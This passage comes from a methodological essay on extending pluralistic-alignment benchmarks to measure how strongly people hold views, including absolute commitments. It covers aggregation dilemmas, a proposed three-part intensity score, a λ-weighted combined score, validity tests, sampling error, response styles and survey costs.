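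Fanaticism is a harder problem. If passion earns extra weight, a resident who understands both sides and feels torn counts for less than one who has never considered the other side. Leaders also gain by making their followers angrier. Ray, Eliaz and Razin (2007) analysed a model in which group members choose between two options and may stay neutral to avoid a deadlock. In large enough groups, the model generally has an outcome in which the minority pushes so much harder than the majority that its effort more than makes up for its smaller numbers.

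The best reply is that a decision-maker can ask why people feel strongly. Some of the 40 residents may run market stalls that depend on the shade, while others may simply hate the idea of visitors from the next town parking there. Both groups could rate the matter 10, but the stallholders have a better claim to extra weight. This reply works, but it requires a moral judgement that the ratings don't contain. Strong feelings are a good reason to look closely at what a minority stands to lose, and that loss can justify overruling a majority more than the strength of feeling can.

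### Absolute commitments as weights or limits

Absolute commitments make it even harder to choose a rule. Suppose the council wants to take account of Eva, who would not agree to felling the lime trees, whatever the benefit.

The council could give Eva's view a very large weight, such as 1,000, while capping everyone else's at 10. If the other 99 residents all want the trees cut down and all write 10, their total is 990, so Eva wins alone. But in a larger town, 101 such residents would outvote her. The weight makes the vote unfair and still doesn't express her commitment. An infinite weight would express it, but if someone on the other side had one too, the council would have to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined. Large weights also give people the most reason to exaggerate, and many who claim an absolute commitment give it up when questioned.

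Alternatively, the council could treat the commitment as a limit. It would first remove every plan that fells the trees, no matter how many clinics the plan would provide, and then choose the best of the rest. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes this structure for AI systems. The system tries to be as competent as possible within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not lie, however much good the lie would do. If no response satisfies every limit, the system refuses the request.

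Kazeev and Phan argue against aligning AI with aggregated human preferences. They want a few fixed limits that apply whatever people prefer, and they don't derive these limits from surveys. A council would be taking a very different approach if it turned every resident's protected value into a limit.

### When limits contradict each other

Suppose a country must either allow payment for kidneys or forbid it. One citizen believes nobody may ever put a price on a body part, which rules out allowing payment. Another believes the state may never stop people from selling what is theirs, which rules out forbidding it. A government that applies both limits has no option left, and more data or a better program can't help because the limits contradict each other.

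If just 1% of people absolutely oppose a practice and another 1% absolutely support it, a random group of 500 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of each. A chatbot can decline to take a side, but a government can't, because leaving the law alone keeps the practice either banned or permitted.

The government could ignore limits held by fewer than, say, 20% of people, but that fails if 30% of people on each side hold absolute limits. It could also let people set limits only on their own lives, so you could refuse to sell your kidney but not stop your neighbour from selling theirs. This works better, but it takes the supporters' side on paid donation and can still produce contradictions. The Institute for New Economic Thinking describes the economist Amartya Sen's proof that a rule can't always give people the final say over even one personal choice each and also respect every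 unanimous preference, a result known as the "impossibility of a Paretian liberal".

Sen's example involves a scandalous book. A prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have a more adventurous acquaintance read it. The acquaintance would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each decides only whether to read it themselves, the acquaintance reads it and the prude doesn't, even though both would prefer the reverse.

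### Reporting a commitment without deciding

A third possibility is to report absolute commitments and leave the decision to someone else. A system could report to the government that 60% of the public oppose paid donation, that 10% would oppose it whatever the benefit, and that 40% would never accept a ban. The same report can include opposing commitments without contradiction, and nobody has to convert them into a common unit. If some people waver when questioned, the report can give a range.

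This is the only one of the three treatments that a survey can support without an added moral rule, and it suits a score meant to show whether a model represents a population. It also fits Kendall and Carey's argument that a well-built political system can do no more than help each side correctly anticipate how the others will react. They doubt that polls asking whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure intensity in a way that helps anyone anticipate these reactions, so a useful report would need better questions.

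However, reporting is not enough when a system has to act. An AI agent that matches donors with patients has to follow some rule about payment, and someone with the authority has to choose that rule. Even an accurate report may not prevent a disaster. Kendall and Carey give the American political system "an A+" for the warning it provided before the Civil War, but the warning did not prevent the war.

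## Building and testing a score that includes intensity

Researchers have most of the parts for a score that includes intensity, but no established benchmark combines them. The design proposed here is one way to do so, but nobody has tried it on real respondents. Its worked figures come from countries X and Y, which both split 60 to 40 on paid kidney donation but differ in how many opponents would never accept it.

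### Answers and intensity from the same people

The human data must record each person's answer together with how strongly they hold it, because separate figures for answers and intensity don't give the joint distribution. For paid donation, the simplest record is whether the person is for or against it and whether any benefit would change their mind. Importance ratings or vote budgets would give more levels of intensity without changing the arithmetic.

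The model has to supply the same two readings. A researcher can ask it what percentage of the population falls into each combination, such as "opposes payment and would never accept it", or have it answer both questions as each of several hundred simulated people. Option probabilities can't serve as the intensity reading because they only describe how often the model gives an answer.

Simulating people is the riskier choice, because a model can match the share of people giving each answer to every question and still combine the answers wrongly. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) give the example of a model that produces the right number of people who are satisfied with their lives and the right number who are happy, but doesn't make them largely the same people. Their remedy has three steps.

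1. One language model learns how often people with a given background choose each answer.
2. A second learns from complete questionnaires, seeing each person's earlier answers before it predicts the next, and then generates whole simulated questionnaires.
3. A program gives some of those questionnaires more weight and others less until their shares match the first model's. It never edits an individual questionnaire, so the combinations stay intact.

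One test used training data from only 1,000 people in the European Social Survey, a long-running survey of values and opinions. Compared with training on single questions, the method reduced the error on combinations of related answers from 0.042 to 0.022 (Jensen–Shannon divergence) and did not change the error on individual answers. A survey of ordinary size may therefore be enough to teach a model which answers go together. But the combinations came from groups of similar statements, and the link between a view and a refusal to trade may be harder to learn.

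Without such training, simulated people tend to answer too consistently. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared models with 263 people who had answered the same 68 statements. The average correlation between answers to two statements was 0.22 for the people and typically 0.36 for the models. A simulated opponent of paid donation might therefore be certain, morally convinced and immovable all at once, because that makes a coherent character. A real opponent may be only one of these.

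*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) offers a way to check such relationships. It calculates how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated in real and simulated data, and compares both the pattern and the size of the correlations. But it uses the average answers of demographic groups, and an intensity score needs individual records. If every group in a country has the same averages, there are no differences between groups from which to calculate correlations, so the check can't detect a problem even if the simulation assigns all the refusals to the wrong people.

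### Enough people to measure a small group

Absolute shares can be small, and small shares need large samples. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a share *p* is about

margin = 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 5% of 200 respondents are absolute opponents, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, so the survey couldn't show which of two models was right if one predicted 3% and the other 7%.

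| Respondents | Margin on a share of 5% |
|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 point |

Weighting usually widens the margins of error. They are wider still for intensity among people who gave a particular answer, because the sample is smaller. If 10% of 200 respondents hold a minority view, the estimate rests on 20 people. If half of those 20 are absolute, the margin of error on that 50% is about 22 percentage points.

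Small samples also make models look worse than they are. The error can't be negative, so chance differences between the sample and the population add to it instead of averaging out to zero. Against those 20 people, even a model with the exact population figures would miss the sample's absolute fraction by about 9 points on average. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė note that a perfect model could not reach the top score on their own scale with only 263 people to compare it with. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, correct for this on some of their polls by subtracting the expected sampling noise from the squared error. For an error that isn't squared, a researcher can simulate many samples of the same size, calculate a perfect model's typical error, and publish it beside the tested model's error.

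### Three numbers side by side

With these data, a researcher can report three numbers for each question.

1. The ordinary match score, by whichever formula suits the question.
2. The intensity error within each answer. This is

   *E* = Σ *p*(*a*) · TV(human *s*|*a*, model *s*|*a*)

   where *p*(*a*) is the share of people who gave answer *a*, and *s*|*a* is how the holders of that answer divide between levels of intensity. The sum runs over all the answers.
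3. The error in the absolute share for each view, with a note of whether the model's figure is too high or too low.

Suppose a model reproduces X perfectly and a researcher judges it against Y. Its match score is 1.0, because both countries are 60% opposed. But 83% of opponents in Y are absolute (50 of every 60), compared with 17% in the model's version (10 of every 60). The total variation between these splits is 0.667, and opponents make up 0.6 of the population, so they contribute 0.40 to the intensity error. If no supporters are absolute in either country, they add nothing and the total is 0.40. The error in the absolute share is also 0.40, since the model gives 10% and the true figure is 50%.

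The second and third numbers agree here because the answer shares are right and intensity has only two levels, but they can differ a good deal in other cases. All the models in this table are judged against Y, where 50% are absolute opponents, 10% are opponents who would give way, and 40% are supporters.

| Absolute opponents, other opponents and supporters, according to the model | Match score | Intensity error | Error in the absolute share |
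|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50%, 40% (a copy of X) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 too low |
| 25%, 5%, 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.25 too low |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 60%, 0%, 40% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 too high |

The second model correctly represents how firm opponents are but produces far too few of them. A developer could correct it with better answer shares. More accurate shares wouldn't improve the copy of X, which needs better information about intensity. The third model produces exactly the right number of absolute opponents but too many opponents who would give way.

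The third number has to be separate for each view. If a model made 10% of X's population absolute and put them all among the supporters, the total would be right but every absolute person would be on the wrong side.

The second number also needs a rule for answers the model never gives. If a model never answers "oppose", it has no intensity distribution for opponents, so the total variation for that answer can't be calculated. Setting it to 1, the worst possible value, stops a model from improving its score by leaving out the people it would get wrong.

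### One combined score

Some users will want a single number, for instance to rank models. Wasserstein distance can provide one if it runs over pairs of answer and intensity instead of answers alone. Moving someone to the other side costs 1, and changing their intensity costs λ, a number that the designer chooses. Changing both costs 1 + λ, the largest possible cost. If *W* is the least total cost of turning the model's population into the real one, then

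combined score = 1 − *W* / (1 + λ)

To turn the copy of X into Y, 40% of the population must change from opponents who would give way into absolute opponents. Nobody changes sides, so *W* is 0.40λ. The score is 0.867 if λ is 0.5, and 0.80 if λ is 1. If λ is 0, intensity doesn't count and the score is 1.0, the same as the ordinary score.

Choosing λ means deciding how much errors about intensity matter compared with errors about direction. With λ set to 1, mistaking a persuadable opponent for an immovable one counts as much as mistaking an opponent for a supporter. A forecaster who only wants to predict the result of a referendum could reasonably set λ close to 0, while a mediator looking for a compromise both sides can accept might set it above 1. No survey can settle which value is right, because that depends on what the score is for.

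The choice can also decide which model comes first.

| Model, judged against Y | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.867 | 0.80 |
| 50% absolute opponents, 25% other opponents, 25% supporters | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.925 |

The copy of X scores higher when λ is below 0.375, and the other model scores higher when λ is above 0.375, so a company could choose a value that favours its own product. The other model's score also rises as λ increases, although the model stays the same, because its main mistake is about sides and dividing by 1 + λ makes that mistake count for less. Scores with different values of λ are therefore not comparable.

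A combined score can also be the same for models with different faults. Suppose a model predicts that everyone in Y opposes payment, half of them absolutely. It leaves out all the supporters, who are 40% of the country, yet with λ at 1 it scores 0.80, the same as the copy of X. Reporting the three separate numbers is safer because they show how the two models' faults differ. Anyone who publishes the combined score should also publish those numbers, the value of λ, and the reason for choosing it.

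### Tests the score should pass

A new measure can follow sensible definitions and still be useless. There are four things to check before relying on this one.

#### It changes when only intensity changes

Chae and colleagues tested their measure by changing the differences between countries in controlled steps and checking that the measure changed with them. We can do the same here by starting with Y and turning a tenth of the population at a time from absolute opponents into opponents who would give way. The match score stays at 1.0, while the intensity error rises from 0 to 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Changing the number of opponents without changing how firm they are should have the opposite effect, as in the second row of the earlier table.

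The formulas guarantee these results, so this mainly tests the researcher's code. A more demanding test would use real populations that give nearly the same answers but differ in how strongly they hold their views. Lim and Baron's Malaysian and American students came close to this on reef fishing. Nearly everyone in both groups opposed it, but far more of the Malaysians opposed it no matter the circumstances. With larger and more representative samples, a researcher could see whether a model's own readings distinguish two such groups.

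#### It gives similar results on a retest

People should mostly give the same intensity reading when they are asked again a few weeks later, and so should models when a researcher repeats or rearranges the questions. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 did so on 15%. When the researchers resampled those answers, the models' overall scores shifted noticeably, but the differences between social groups held steady. They conclude that a model's exact score means little by itself.

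Changing a question's format can affect a model's answers more than repeating the question does. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) took questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversed the order of the answer options and changed how models had to respond. These superficial changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

That suggests that, to pass, a model's score must vary less between retests than the difference a researcher wants to interpret. If reversing the options moves a model's absolute share by 15 points, its score can't support a claim that the model reproduces a 10-point difference between Malaysia and the United States.

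#### It predicts behavior that answer shares don't

This is the most important test, because it could show that the intensity data aren't worth collecting. A survey team could measure answers and intensity in 40 districts and later offer people in each one a compromise, such as paid donation limited to patients who would otherwise die within a year. The team would then predict how many people accept in each district, once from the answer shares alone and once from the shares plus intensity, and check both predictions on districts it had not used to fit them. If adding intensity doesn't reduce the error, a score meant to predict whether people will accept a compromise shouldn't include it.

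The test should cover several kinds of behavior, because letters and donations depend partly on how well each side is organized, as they did with gun permits, while accepting or refusing a compromise in an interview takes no organization. The model's intensity readings need the same test as the human ones, because a model could closely match survey figures that don't predict behavior.

Huang and colleagues tried something similar by simulating a business decision. They surveyed people about small treats and had simulated customers state how often they buy and what they pay. They used these linked answers to choose a price and an amount of stock, then calculated the profit from the answers of 97 real people whom the models had not seen. An untrained model overestimated demand so badly that about 880 items per 1,000 potential customers would have gone unsold. The method that learned from whole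 questionnaires gave the highest simulated profit, but with only 97 people its lead over the nearest rival could have been due to chance, so a behavior test for intensity would need many more people.

#### Emphatic wording alone can't raise it

A developer who wants a better intensity score might train a model to sound fervent. Suppose a model describes every opponent of paid donation as absolute. Measured against Y, its intensity error is 0.10, compared with 0.40 for the copy of X. Measured against X, where most opponents would give way, its error is 0.50. A benchmark therefore also needs questions on which people hold their views loosely, because one made up only of bitterly contested questions would reward fervor.

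The intensity reading should also come from the model's answers about what people would accept or refuse, not from the tone of its writing. A researcher can check this by running the same model twice, once with an added instruction to write emphatically. Words such as "utterly" and "beyond question" should not change any of the three numbers by more than they normally vary between repeat runs. This test would be hard to pass if the score came from the text itself, because even the ranking method of Kim and colleagues gave different scores when the prompt was reworded.

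### The October 2026 reporting standard

The survey of pluralistic alignment by Wu and Bodhwani, which covers work up to October 2026, proposes a minimum standard for reporting results. Researchers should state

- which kind of pluralism they claim,
- which people the model is supposed to match, and how the survey selected them,
- how they collected the human judgments and the possible answers,
- how they obtained the model's answers or probabilities,
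- which measure tests the claim.

Conclusions about subgroups should come with the number of people in each group and the uncertainty.

A score that includes intensity needs all of this, and some of it matters more than usual because absolute groups are small and the wording of a refusal question affects how many people refuse. But the survey doesn't recommend measuring intensity, in the standard or anywhere else. The closest it comes is a remark in an appendix about people who label data, which advises researchers to preserve who disagrees with whom, on which items, "and with what confidence". Its list of 70 works includes MixDPO and VALUEFLOW, which both deal with strength of preference, but classifies them by other features. Researchers could therefore meet the standard in full while claiming that a model that copied X matches Y. The standard could prevent this by also requiring them to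 report how they measured intensity and the table of answers by intensity for both the people and the model.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate their check for missing answers with a subgroup that splits 70%, 20% and 10% across three answers, and a model that gives 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation is only 0.10, but the model has dropped an answer that 10% of the subgroup chose.

The check works just as well on combinations of answer and intensity, where it can find errors that the original check misses. Suppose a model of X has no absolute opponents, so its population is 60% opponents who would all give way and 40% supporters. The model passes the original check because both answers are present in the right proportions, but the check on combinations shows that absolute opponents, who should be 10% of the population, are missing.

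Researchers need to be more careful with empty cells in the human data. If 1% of a country holds a view absolutely, a random sample of 200 people will include none of them about 13% of the time. Researchers shouldn't mark a model down for including a group that their survey missed because the sample was too small.

### Scale ends and translation

Intensity is harder to compare between countries than within one, because people use rating scales differently. Psychologists call the habit of choosing the end points, whatever the question, an *extreme response style*. According to *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*, this habit can vary systematically between cultures, and Americans may be relatively prone to it.

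Suppose half the people in each of two countries care deeply about paid donation. In the first country, 40% of those people tick "extremely important", and in the second 80% do, so the survey results are 20% and 40%. A model that correctly treated the two countries as alike would give the same figure for both, so it would appear to be at least 10 points out on at least one.

Differences in how people use a response scale can produce apparent findings. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) reanalyzed a study of love in 45 countries. The original study reported that the intensity of love rises with a country's development up to a point, then falls. After the reanalysis adjusted for how readily each country's respondents chose the ends of the scale, this curve was about half as pronounced, and the data were also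 consistent with no curve.

In *Correcting for Extreme Response Style*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2023) compared two common statistical corrections for this style and found that they are based on different ideas of extreme responding, and so predict different answers. Ulitzsch and colleagues advise trying several plausible corrections and reporting how much the result depends on the choice. An intensity score could follow this advice by giving the intensity error as a range.

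Another remedy is to have all respondents rate the same described person. The survey could describe someone like Dov, who goes to every council meeting about the lime trees but would give way for a large enough offer, and ask how strongly that person feels. If respondents in one country rate Dov 9 and those in another rate him 7, the difference suggests how to make their ratings of themselves comparable. This works only if people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to Dov.

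Wightman and colleagues scored a useful baseline, an imaginary model that always chooses the middle of the scale. It has no opinions, so if it matches one group better than another, that must be because the groups use the scale differently. Scale use mostly did not explain the real differences between social groups, but it could explain part of the pattern for models that often chose the middle. The equivalent baseline for intensity is an imaginary model that assigns absolute views to the same fraction of people on every question in every country. A real model should do clearly better than that before anyone credits it with information about how strongly people feel.

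Answers to questions about refusing a trade depend less on how people habitually use rating scales, because each option describes something a person would or wouldn't accept. Some respondents may still choose the refusal because it usually comes last and sounds the most forceful. Including a few trivial questions can reveal this habit. If 15% of a country's respondents say that no benefit could justify changing the color of their rubbish bins, some of their refusals on other subjects probably also reflect how they answer surveys rather than how strongly they hold their views.

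Translation can also affect the answers. In some languages the obvious word for "benefit" may suggest money or a welfare payment, and people who would refuse cash might still accept a payment system that saved lives. A survey team can check for this by randomly assigning bilingual respondents to one language version or the other and seeing whether the absolute share differs. Wightman and colleagues questioned the models only in English, although most of the survey's respondents live in countries with other languages. A researcher scoring intensity should test the model with the wording respondents saw as well as an English version, and report any difference between the results.

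### Cost

Good intensity data are expensive, mainly because researchers need to interview the same people twice. In the 2018 study of vote budgets, only 44% of respondents took part again four months later. At that rate, a team that wants 1,000 people in the second interview has to start with about 2,300. The team could save money by asking everyone the short refusal question, following up in depth with a random fifth, and using their answers to estimate how many of the other refusals would have held.

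Bang and colleagues measured how well language models could stand in for some survey respondents when estimating ordinary answer shares. They count a model as equivalent to *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. Across 961 questions from older surveys, sixteen models were each equivalent to between 6 and 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls held after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49.

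The same unit makes the third number of the intensity report easier to interpret. If a model is typically off by 10 points on absolute shares of around 30%, its estimates are about as accurate as a poll of 21 people.

Replacing respondents with models would defeat the purpose of this score, because the benchmark would partly compare the model with itself. Using a different model as the reference wouldn't solve this. Bang and colleagues found that the two strongest models were much closer to each other than to the real results. When the better one missed by more than five points, the other erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

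The human data should also be new. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey but between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programs. This gap suggests it may have seen some of the published results. A team building an intensity benchmark would have to keep the survey results private until after the test and replace some of the questions from time to time.

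Models can still help the team decide where to spend its money. Half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst. On Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA, which cover many people who are underrepresented online, the model's predictions were only as informative as answers from 13 to 17 respondents. Bang and colleagues recommend keeping human interviews for such populations and for questions where a mistake would be serious. These populations and questions are also good places to start measuring intensity.

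The cheapest approach is to add a refusal question to a few items in a large existing survey. The latest wave of the European Social Survey that Wightman and colleagues used had 50,116 respondents, with national samples ranging from 685 in Cyprus to 2,865 in Italy. With samples of that size, the margin of error on an absolute share of 5% would be about 1.6 percentage points in Cyprus and 0.8 in Italy, before any allowance for weighting. For a group of 100 people in either country, it would be more than 4 points, almost as large as the share itself.
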